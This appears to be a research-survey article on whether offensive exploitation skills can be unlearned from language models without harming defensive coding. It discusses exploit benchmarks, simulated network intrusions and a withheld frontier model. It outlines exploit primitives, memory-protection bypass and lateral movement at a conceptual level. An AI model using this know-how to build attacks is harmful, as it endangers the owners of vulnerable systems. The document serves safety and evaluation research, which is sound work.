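# Removing offensive exploitation skills from language models while keeping defensive coding ability

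## What is to be removed, and why cybersecurity is a hard test

A large language model learns from large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. The strongest models can now write software, find and fix its flaws, and turn some of those flaws into attacks on computers. Removing offensive exploitation skills means changing a model, or how its developer trains it, so that it can no longer build attacks but can still write software and find and fix flaws. Cybersecurity is a hard test of this because attackers and defenders read the same code, look for the same flaws and use many of the same tools.

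### One flaw, seen from both sides

Suppose a company has a sign-in screen at its front desk. Visitors type a name, and the program copies it into a stretch of memory with room for 64 characters. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, so a 500-character name overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit.

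A tester who types 500 letters and watches the screen crash has a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real. The crash is a nuisance but gives the tester no control over the machine. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to benefit an attacker, for instance by overwriting neighbouring memory so precisely that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. Because modern systems have defences against this kind of flaw, an attacker usually gains several partial powers first, such as reading or writing memory at a chosen address, and combines them into a full exploit. Security researchers call each partial power an exploit primitive.

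The sign-in screen holds little worth stealing, so the attacker will try to get from there to the payroll server or an administrator's account. Going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and avoiding detection by security software or staff along the way is called evasion. The defender can close the flaw with a patch, which is a change to the program. Here, one added line that rejects long names would be enough. But anyone who reads the patch also learns where the flaw was, and machines remain vulnerable until their owners install it.

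FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, contained a flaw of this sort for 17 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that copied data from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, although its only length check allowed about 400 bytes. An outsider with no account could take complete control of a server running the affected file-sharing service. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found the flaw and wrote the exploit without human help after the first request.

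The gap between crashing a program and exploiting it can be measured. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran arbitrary code inside the engine on 21 of the 41, while no other model did so on any of them under the same conditions.

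### A hazard made of procedure

Most of the facts an attacker needs are public. Databases list known vulnerabilities, manuals explain how operating systems arrange memory, and security researchers publish exploit code with commentary. Far fewer people can apply these facts to an unfamiliar target, which means reading the code, guessing where it breaks, running it, working out why the guess was wrong, and starting again, perhaps for weeks. Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing a "mostly mechanical process" of chaining together well-understood primitives. They add that most humans who do this work don't invent new techniques either.

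One of their experiments shows that a model can turn public information about flaws into working exploits. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, all reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The researchers estimate that such work used to take a skilled person days to weeks per flaw. The model wrote one of the more difficult exploits in less than a day, at a cost of under $2,000.

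The model relied partly on recall, and in a few cases it referred to exploit walkthroughs that other people had already published. But it also found and exploited flaws that nobody had reported, so its training text cannot have contained them. Deleting every fact about known vulnerabilities would leave that ability largely intact.

Some other hazards depend on a few facts that specialists do not publish, such as a decisive step in making a weapon. A developer can remove much of the danger by removing those facts from a model, because users cannot easily look them up or work them out.

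### Unlearning, and four ways to get no exploit

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the model loses chosen knowledge or skill and keeps the rest. Developers use it because retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted material costs too much. They use two collections of text, a forget set of material the model is trained to lose and a retain set that protects what it should keep. For cyber material, the forget set might contain articles on exploit development, and the retain set might contain ordinary programs and programming manuals.

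Collateral damage is the loss of wanted ability that comes with removing unwanted ability. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the way a model stores what it learns across entangled weights, so that no ability can be removed from a single place. The problem is worse for a procedural skill like exploitation. Documents about exploits are easy to collect, but the debugging and reasoning about memory that exploitation relies on also fill ordinary programming texts, which belong in the retain set.

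Shankar and colleagues' survey separates three depths of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the model's internal traces of the knowledge weaken. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They consider true forgetting the minimum meaningful defence where the knowledge is hazardous, but found no method that reliably achieves it. Even true forgetting may be too weak a standard for exploitation, because a model that never saw the forget set might still assemble the skill from everything else it learnt.

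Someone who asks a model for an exploit and doesn't get one cannot tell why from the failure alone, because there are at least four possible reasons.

- **The model cannot do it.** It tries, with nothing holding it back, and fails. Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview, came close to this: it found vulnerabilities well, but its success rate at building exploits unaided was near zero.
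- **Its developer never trained it to.** This is a fact about the model's history, and it does not settle what the model can do. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and still reports that it got better at identifying vulnerabilities.
- **The model refuses.** The skill is there, and training has taught the model to decline. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model and its tests, the company mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards at all.
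- **A separate filter blocks the request.** The model may be both able and willing, but another system stops the exchange.

Removal aims to make a model unable to carry out offensive exploitation. Developers can try to achieve this by unlearning or by leaving cyber material or tasks out of training. Products often combine limits on ability with other safeguards. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried during training to "differentially reduce" cyber abilities and also released the model behind a system that blocks risky requests. A customer who gets no exploit from such a product therefore learns very little about what the model itself can do.

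### April 2026: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It instead gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had not required the restriction.

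The company was more worried about exploitation than discovery. Cheng and colleagues write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to both turn vulnerabilities into primitives and combine the primitives into complete attacks. This ability increased abruptly from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. (The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these were not attacks on Firefox as people use it.) Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning.

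Outside evidence supports much of this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. Bathgate reported in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulated networks had no active defenders and set off no security alerts, so the result is stronger evidence of the model's ability to move laterally through a weakly protected network than of its ability to evade detection.

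Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one argument from sceptics who thought the alarm was overdone, which is that GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, scored about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is evidence that Mythos Preview was not unique, but it hardly makes removal less pressing, since more than one developer had such a model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) had already reported, from an unnamed source, that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies.

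The restricted model was also very useful. By early June the first partners, roughly 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic had kept the hacking skill and put controls around it. A model with only that skill removed would need fewer controls.

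### Where Anthropic says the ability came from

Whether anyone can build such a model depends partly on how Mythos Preview acquired its skill, which Anthropic explains only briefly. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They say the same improvements made the model substantially better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing announcement likewise calls the cyber capabilities "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that the model carries out many steps on its own.

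Anthropic denies that it set out to train the model for these abilities, but it does not claim that the training data contained no security material. The system card describes the data only in general terms, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public internet contains many vulnerability reports and exploit write-ups, and the model's references to published walkthroughs suggest that it had learnt from some of them. Outsiders cannot check this because the data are proprietary.

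The safest reading is that general progress in coding and reasoning was enough to produce strong exploitation skill in a model whose training data probably included a fair amount about security. It is an open question whether the same progress would have produced that skill without the security material, and the answer matters a great deal for withheld training. The account is discouraging for unlearning either way because, if Anthropic is right, there was no separate training in exploitation whose effects a developer could try to reverse.

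Opus 4.6 is the best reason to keep trying to separate the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. It was good at the first and nearly useless at the second, so a model can have one without much of the other, at least at some level of general skill. This gap arose without anyone removing anything, but it disappeared in Mythos Preview. It is unclear whether a developer could deliberately maintain it in a model that strong.

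### The two conditions

A successful removal has to meet two conditions. The first is that offensive skill falls on real tasks. Given actual software, the usual tools and plenty of time, the model should fail to build exploits, move through a network or avoid detection where the unaltered model would have succeeded. A lower score on a written test about hacking is weak evidence of this, because the hazard lies mostly in being able to carry out the steps of an attack. A refusal is not evidence that the model has lost the skill.

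The second condition is that defensive coding ability does not fall. The altered model should find and patch vulnerabilities, and write and review ordinary software, as well as it did before. Either condition is easy to meet alone, because a developer could ruin the model to meet the first or leave it unchanged to meet the second.

Proofs of concept are hard to classify because they are a routine part of a good bug report and also the first step towards an exploit. Anthropic draws a line close to them in its monitoring of Mythos Preview. It classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, with some harmless purposes but the potential for significant harm, and puts vulnerability detection in a milder class where harmless use is frequent. Removal along the same line would have to take away the model's ability to turn a crash into control of the machine, while keeping its ability to work from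 source code to a crash.

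## Which coding skills each stage of an attack uses

An attack on a company's network involves several different jobs, most of which use skills that programmers and system administrators also have. Exploitation skills can be removed with little loss of other coding ability only if some of those jobs need skills that other computing work does not. Security workers have two standard ways of dividing an attack into parts, both originally developed for defence.

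### Two maps of an attack

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin set out the older map, the kill chain, in their 2011 paper *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The paper was concerned with well-funded, trained intruders who pursue the same kind of target for years. At the time, anti-virus software concentrated on vulnerabilities, and incident response usually assumed that the break-in had already succeeded. The kill chain divides an intrusion into seven steps, and a defender has a chance to stop it at each one. An intruder researches the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, triggers a vulnerability, installs a program that keeps access, opens a channel for sending it commands, and then does whatever they came to do.

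MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, built the more detailed map, called ATT&CK. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues trace it to exercises in which MITRE staff imitated known intruders on the organisation's own network, to get better at detecting them after a break-in. ATT&CK is a matrix of tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal of the intruder, such as lateral movement, and a technique is one way of achieving it. ATT&CK covers what happens after the break-in in much more detail than the kill chain, which puts most of it in its last step.

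Both maps list what attackers do, which is what a defender needs to know, but removing skills from a model requires knowing what attackers have to be good at. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from the security company Irregular, comes closer to this with a list of skills for testing AI models. The list covers reconnaissance, building attack tools, using them, staying hidden, and finding and exploiting flaws. It deliberately leaves out general coding. Irregular thinks a high correlation between coding and cyber skill is "probably true", but sees no good way to draw a clear boundary between them. The division below of each stage's skills into shared and specific ones is therefore a matter of judgement.

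| Stage | What it takes | What programmers or defenders also need | What looks specific to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Searching public sources, mapping exposed machines, piecing together a network's layout | Nearly all of it, for keeping inventories and checking what outsiders can see | Profiling staff in order to deceive them |
| Finding a flaw | Reading unfamiliar code, testing odd inputs, debugging | All of it | Very little |
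| Building an exploit | Debugging, knowledge of memory and compilers, long trial and error | Debugging, memory, compilers | Building exploit primitives, getting past memory protections |
| Gaining a foothold | Delivering an exploit or a deceptive message, installing a program that keeps access | Scripting, networking, installing software remotely | Writing deceptive messages and malicious software |
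| Raising privileges | Understanding accounts, permissions and settings, sometimes a further exploit | Permissions, checking settings for mistakes | The further exploit, where one is needed |
| Moving laterally | System administration, remote login, handling passwords and keys | Nearly all of it | Using stolen credentials |
| Evading detection | Knowing what security software records, changing tools and behaviour to suit | Knowing what it records, reading logs | Changing tools and behaviour to avoid alarms, leaving few traces |
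| Acting on the goal | Searching databases, copying or encrypting files, scripting | Nearly all of it | Little except the purpose |

The last column has little in it for most stages. An intruder with an administrator's password can log in and run the same commands as the administrator, and one of the skills Irregular tests is using a system's built-in tools for lateral movement. A model that can administer a company's computers already knows most of what it would need to move through the network with stolen credentials, and unlearning a forget set of exploit write-ups would not remove that knowledge.

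"The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview got through, tests a mix of these skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it as about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move laterally until it reaches a protected database. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the simulation, estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model that had lost only the ability to exploit memory flaws might still get through much of the test.

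Evasion is one of two entries in the last column that stand out as candidates for separable skills. Irregular's examples include working on a machine without triggering its security software, leaving little evidence for investigators, and hiding who was responsible. Ordinary programmers have no use for these skills. Analysts who write detection rules have to recognise evasion, but that takes less skill than evading an active defence well. But a large part of evasion is knowing what a computer logs and when, which every competent administrator knows. There is little public evidence on how good models are at evasion, though AISI says it is adding active defences to its simulated networks.

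The other candidate is getting past memory protections, on which there is much better evidence.

### From a missing length check to running code

A reviewer reading the code for the earlier sign-in screen, which has room for 64 characters, may notice that it copies the visitor's name without checking the length. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program enormous numbers of random inputs, may trigger the same flaw without anyone reading the code. In either case, someone ends up typing 500 letters and watching the screen crash.

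Programs often crash some time after the mistake that caused the crash, so the defender has to work backwards. They open a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its memory, and see that the program tried to use a stored value that now consists of letters from the name. They trace those letters back to the copying step and find the root cause, which is that the programmer assumed nobody's name would be longer than 64 characters. They add the check and type the 500 letters again to confirm that the screen rejects them. A careful defender also searches the rest of the program for the same mistake and keeps the long name as a permanent test.

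The attacker does the same work as far as the debugger, including finding out which stored value the name has overwritten. They then ask what the program would do next with that value, and whether they can choose it. On a modern computer, they can't immediately run their own instructions, because the operating system shuffles the layout of memory each time the program starts and blocks stored data from running as code. So the attacker looks for exploit primitives, which here are a way to make the program reveal part of its memory and a way to change memory at a place they choose. If the attacker can combine these, they can make the program run instructions they picked.

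The defender and the attacker both read the code, produce the crash and debug it. Once they understand the crash, the defender traces it back to the programmer's mistake, while the attacker works out what the damaged memory controls.

### How ExploitBench measures the attacker's path

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades how far a model gets along the attacker's path. Lee and Brumley argue that most earlier tests counted a crash as a success or gave one pass or fail for the whole exploit, which hid where a model got stuck. ExploitBench's 41 flaws are all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which also runs WebAssembly (a compact format for programs on web pages). Other people reported all of them in 2024 or later. V8 is a hard target. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw against the version of V8 in use, even when a patch already exists.

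The model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, and tools for building and debugging the engine. Lee and Brumley supply no proof of concept of their own, but many of the patches include a test that already achieves some lower-tier results. The model has 300 turns, each consisting of reasoning and one action, and can submit any number of attempts. Lee and Brumley ran every model three times on each flaw and pooled the results.

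Each flaw has up to 16 flags, in five tiers that count down from 5 to 1. Moving from tier 3 to tier 2 means escaping V8's sandbox, an isolated region of memory meant to contain the damage when something goes wrong.

| Tier | Flags | What the model must do | How the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Make the engine run the function and the lines that the patch changed | Records which parts of the code ran |
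| 4 | 3 | Trigger the flaw | Runs the same input on the vulnerable and the patched engine and compares the results |
| 3 | 4 | Gain primitives inside the sandbox | Sets up random values in memory and tests whether the model's code can read or change them |
| 2 | 5 | Learn where parts of the program are, and read and write memory outside the sandbox | Uses fresh random values outside the sandbox |
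| 1 | 2 | Redirect the program, then run code of the model's choosing | Tests for a jump to a random address, then for a random label that only the attacker's own code could have set |

A program, rather than a person or AI model, grades the attempts. It runs each one three times with memory rearranged and gives credit only if it works every time, so a model can't rely on copying an address from a published exploit. When Lee and Brumley audited the runs afterwards, they found 429 submissions that contained a fixed address of this kind, none of which had earned credit.

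In the sign-in screen example, tier 4 is the crash. A defender would stop there and write the patch, but ExploitBench provides the patch at the start. The benchmark can therefore show whether removal has reduced one kind of offensive skill, but other tests would be needed to show that patching ability had survived. It also doesn't test evasion or keeping access after a break-in. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a success rate for real attacks.

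The eight publicly available models in the study climbed the lower part of the ladder and then mostly stopped. Each reached the patched code in at least 38 of the 41 cases. They triggered between 5 and 27 of the flaws. Five of the eight built any primitive inside the sandbox, and the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 16 flaws. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox, on two flaws, and it ran code of its own on one of these when Lee and Brumley let it use OpenAI's coding tool. (The unreleased Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18. The public leaderboard gives 21 for runs with occasional hints, as The Decoder reported.)

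When given the patch, several public models were fairly good at triggering flaws but almost unable to exploit them. Opus 4.6 had shown much the same pattern, though no one had removed any of its skills. The strongest exploiter was also the best at triggering flaws, with 37 of the 41, so no model in the study had the attacker's skill of exploiting flaws without the defender's skill of triggering them.

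The public models did best on WebAssembly flaws in which the engine mistakes one type of data for another. The relevant code is compact, so a model can reason about all of it with the patch in hand. None of these models built a primitive from a flaw in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine instructions while it runs. Such flaws require a model to follow a program through several rounds of optimisation and understand when each round happens. Mythos Preview, the best exploiter, exploited both kinds of flaw. Compiler developers routinely follow code through a compiler, so at least part of the skill that the upper tiers require and the other models lack looks general.

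However, Lee and Brumley also noticed that when models did build primitives, they drew on patterns learned in training, including how certain types of flaw behave and how people have turned them into primitives before. Lee and Brumley compare this to how human exploit researchers work. Such techniques are specific to exploitation and come from documents that a developer could put in a forget set, though a strong model might work them out again.

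Outside memory flaws, it is harder to separate the attacker's work from the defender's. Lee and Brumley say that exploiting a flaw in a web application is essentially one step: the attacker either gets the database or doesn't. A tester who demonstrates the flaw has therefore done most of what an attacker would do, which leaves little specialised skill for a developer to remove from a model. Defenders also have reason to take some of the attacker's later steps. A security team with hundreds of reports wants to know which flaws only cause a crash and which give control of the machine, and Lee and Brumley suggest using their ladder to decide what to patch first. A model that could do nothing beyond causing a crash would be worse at sorting these reports.

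### Do coding and cyber skill rise together?

The strongest general argument against separating offensive skills from defensive ones is that models get better at attacks as they get better at everything else. On AISI's hardest self-contained hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, AISI took this to mean that the skill is a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, which is also how Anthropic had explained Mythos Preview.

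Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a more cautious version of AISI's statement, saying that if the skill is emerging from general progress, more of it could follow quickly. General progress would explain why two rival developers reached a similar level in the same spring. But the cautious version is better because AISI tested finished models, and test scores can't show how much security material or practice went into training them.

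The two models were also less alike than those scores suggest. Epoch AI points out that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models nearly reached the maximum score. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

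Epoch AI could not establish a comparable jump in finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, and their lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Models may therefore have improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them between one generation and the next, as one would expect if the two skills are partly separate. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, though, because no public test of finding them in source code is still hard enough to distinguish the best models.

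Recent estimates also suggest that models are improving at similar rates on cyber and software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for cyber tasks. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from the research non-profit METR. AISI's November 2025 estimate for cyber tasks was 8 months, so the similarity is recent and could be partly luck. Similar growth rates also don't show that one ability depends on the other.

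No study seems to have correlated coding scores with exploitation scores across a large number of models. The closest is Epoch AI's comparison of general benchmarks, which uses rank correlation (1 when two tests put models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated). The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. Cyber was not one of the categories. In a related Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and every test, including the coding ones, contributes to it positively.

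Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and cyber, but correlating them over time would be partly circular because Epoch AI scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as its general index (*Domain-specific ECI*). The general index now includes ExploitBench (*Included benchmarks*).

Anyone running the missing study would also need to choose the test setup carefully, because it can change which model scores higher. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models, examines how such choices affect scores and comparisons. In ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives for 16 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 13 when neither was prompted along the way. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to keep going and submit work, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs broke off early.

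### What a correlation across models leaves open

Even if the study existed and found a correlation of 0.9, the correlation would describe differences between models, so it would not show that a developer can't remove exploitation skills from one model. Among schoolchildren, arithmetic and spelling skills are correlated, mostly because older children are better at both. Yet a stroke can take away an adult's arithmetic and leave their spelling intact.

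In symbols, let model *i* have general ability *G*, an ability *C* that matters only for coding, and an ability *X* that matters only for exploitation.

coding score of model *i* = *G<sub>i</sub>* + *C<sub>i</sub>*

exploitation score of model *i* = *G<sub>i</sub>* + *X<sub>i</sub>*

If the three parts vary independently of one another, and *C* and *X* vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is

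Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*X*))

where Var is the variance, or how widely a quantity differs between models. Take a collection that runs from small old models to large new ones, so that Var(*G*) is 9 and Var(*X*) is 1. The correlation is 0.9. Keep only models released in the same few months, so that Var(*G*) falls to 1, and it drops to 0.5, although no model has changed. (Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, which include tests taken by models released years apart.) In both collections, a developer who could bring *X* down to nothing in one model would lower its exploitation score and leave its coding score where it was.

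This assumes that there is an *X* worth removing. Exploitation may be mostly *G* applied to memory, at least in the strongest models, and lowering it would then mean lowering *G* and everything that depends on it. A correlation of 0.9 could occur in either case. A low correlation would be more encouraging because it would mean that the specific parts are large, but it would not show how to remove one.

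Some evidence suggests that a model can be good at coding without being good at security. *TOSSS* (2026) tested whether models choose the safer of two pieces of code, and models built for coding did not necessarily do well. Codestral 2508, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 0.68 on C and C++ code, where the average was 0.756 and guessing would give about 0.5. However, the test measures a defensive skill, and it is another comparison between models.

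A change within one family of models is closer to what removal requires. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a set of small models trained to specialise in cybersecurity. The researchers worried that so much material about insecure code might teach the models to write it. It mostly didn't, and on secure-coding tests CyberPal 2.0 came close to instruction-tuned models that had been further trained to give safer responses. These tests measure how often a model avoids insecure coding practices, not how well it programs. The training also added a skill rather than removing one, and a model can learn a new subject without disturbing old ones much more easily than it can forget a subject that others depend on.

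## Whether writing secure code requires knowing how exploits work

Removing exploitation skill from a model might make its ordinary coding worse, and how much worse depends partly on whether secure programming uses that skill. Security teachers disagreed about whether human programmers use it to write secure code long before language models could write code.

### Two views of what a programmer has to know

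On one view, programmers can write secure code by following rules, without any skill at attacking. A memory-safe language checks every memory access automatically, so a sign-in screen written in one would reject a 500-character name or stop with an error, even if its programmer knew nothing about overflows. Parameterised database queries send the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. Checking the length of data before copying it prevents many of the remaining memory flaws. Least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions it needs, limits the damage when the other rules fail.

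This view fits how people produce software. *On the Security Mindsets of Computer Science Students* (2021) describes a growing number of software authors with little formal training, and argues that nobody should expect them to be security experts. Experts who have thought about the attacks make many of the security decisions when they write libraries such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption, and thousands of programmers then use those libraries.

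On the opposing view, defenders must be able to reason like attackers. A large program may break secure coding rules in hundreds of places, and knowing the rules isn't enough to tell which of these an outsider can reach or what they would gain there. It also isn't enough to tell whether a patch has closed every path to the flaw or only the one in the bug report. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) adds that offensive research shows which defences work in practice. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to AI in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They think defenders need agents that attack systems in controlled settings, because finding flaws is not enough to predict how attackers will use them.

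Knowing how exploits work can mean several things, though. Pournaghshband quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier in lecture slides from *Teaching the Security Mindset to CS 1 Students*: "You don't have to exploit the vulnerabilities you find". Schneier argued that people who never think like an attacker will miss most security problems. He was asking for a way of looking at code rather than skill in building attacks.

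### Recognising, explaining and building

Knowledge of a software vulnerability can be divided into three levels. The first is recognising a dangerous pattern, such as a sign-in screen that copies a name without checking its length. The second is being able to explain the danger, which here means knowing that a long name overwrites neighbouring memory, that any visitor can type one, and that the overwritten value may affect what the program does next. The third is being able to build the exploit, which means knowing how to choose a name that makes the computer run the attacker's instructions despite its memory protections.

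*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle security requests that could help attackers or defenders, similarly splits each of 430 tasks into security analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. In one example, poor error handling in PHP, a language for websites, could make a function write outside its own memory. The analysis describes the flaw's cause and the affected component, and the proof of concept only makes PHP crash under a memory checker.

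A proof of concept belongs near the top of the explaining level. Writing one requires knowing which input reaches the flaw, but not how to turn the crash into control of the program. Labels won't help a developer separate proofs of concept from full exploits in training data, because public code collections use "PoC" and "exploit" inconsistently, as *CyberDualEval* notes.

### What four defensive tasks require

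Writing secure new code mostly requires recognising unsafe patterns. For example, a programmer building the search box on a shop's website can avoid a vulnerability by using a parameterised query instead of pasting the visitor's text into a database command, perhaps without knowing what an attacker would have typed.

Recognition works less well when the code contains nothing that looks wrong. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) gave models 21 short programs, each with one well-known flaw. The models repaired 77% overall, and the best repaired 90%. They did worst when the fix required adding something new rather than replacing existing code with a safer version. An outdated password function can be replaced with a modern one, but to add a check that a requested file lies inside the permitted folder, the programmer has to realise that somebody might ask for a file elsewhere.

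Reviewing code requires explaining why it is unsafe. In the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, the vulnerable code did check the length of its input, so a reviewer looking only for a missing check would have approved it. To see the problem, a reviewer had to compare the length the check allowed with the space that was left, then work out who controlled the data. An outsider with no account could control it, which also shows that the flaw is serious. Knowing how to build exploits can refine the judgement of how serious a flaw is when it is unclear whether an attacker could take control or only cause a crash.

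Patching a flaw also requires being able to explain it well enough to look for other routes to it. A programmer might limit the sign-in screen's keyboard field to 64 characters, so that typing 500 letters no longer crashes the screen. But if the screen also reads names from visitors' badges, a long name on a badge still reaches the unchecked copying step and overwrites the same memory. The length check belongs at the copying step, where it covers both routes.

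*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete fix of this kind that remained in plexus-utils, a widely used Java library, for more than nine years. The library unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could place a file outside the destination folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's full path. This stopped the reported attack, but the check ignored where folder names end. If the destination was "reports", a file bound for the neighbouring folder "reports_old" also passed. The 2025 fix made the comparison respect the end of the folder's name. The maintainers had understood the weakness and where it was in 2016, and got only the boundary wrong. Finding the gap requires asking, as an attacker would, what else could get past the check, but it doesn't require knowledge of exploit primitives or memory protections.

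Designing mitigations, which make a whole class of flaws harder to exploit without fixing each one, is the task most likely to require knowing how exploits are built. For instance, exploits often begin by making the program reveal a memory address, and a designer who didn't know this would overestimate the protection that randomizing the memory layout gives. Some mitigations don't require this knowledge because they remove the flaws altogether, as moving to a memory-safe language does. For the rest, at least one person on the team should know how attackers would respond.

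### Evidence from security teaching

Security courses are a natural place to look for evidence that attack skill makes people better defenders. Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (2015), studied 75 students in an introductory security class at New York University. The students had a week to write a program that let users read, overwrite or extend a file only with the right permissions, then another week to write attacks on one another's programs. Cappos and Weiss, in *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors*, had designed such assignments to need very little background knowledge, so the results reflect reasoning more than technical experience.

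The researchers ran 325 valid attack programs against 61 working defences, for a total of 19,825 trials. Students who wrote good defences also tended to write good attacks, but good attackers did not reliably write good defences. Since a correlation is the same in both directions, this difference must mean that strong attackers varied more in defensive skill than strong defenders did in attacking skill. Students whose attacks could break their own defence had typically written a very poor defence.

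Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that teaching may work better if it emphasises defence, but acknowledge that their results do not prove causation. Every student did the attack and defence halves in the same order, and no group only defended. Strong programmers may simply have done well at both. The study is still some evidence against the view that learning to attack is enough to make someone good at defending.

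In *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021), 81 industry and 14 academic participants judged training games for programmers. They found purely defensive challenges more suitable for raising awareness of secure coding than challenges that mixed attack and defence, although they rated both kinds well. These opinions don't show whether the participants wrote safer code afterwards.

Offensive teaching also has support. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019) cites work by Vigna and by Mink for the view that offensive training is an effective way to learn information security. But information security is broader than writing secure code, which has received little attention. *Applications of Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics* (2023), a review of research using data from cybersecurity training, counted 18 papers on offensive skills, 22 on defensive skills and only 4 on secure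 programming. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) noted a lack of experiments on whether security education and experience work. The teaching literature cited here does not settle the dispute.

### Models that learn to write and repair code safely

Experiments on models are easier to run, and since 2025 researchers have tested generated code for both function and security. *SecureVibe* (2026) defines a "security gap" as the share of solutions that work minus the share that also pass the security tests. Training models to plan and test for security raised their scores on two security benchmarks not used in training, BaxBench and SusVibes. Their scores also rose on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix reported problems in real software projects.

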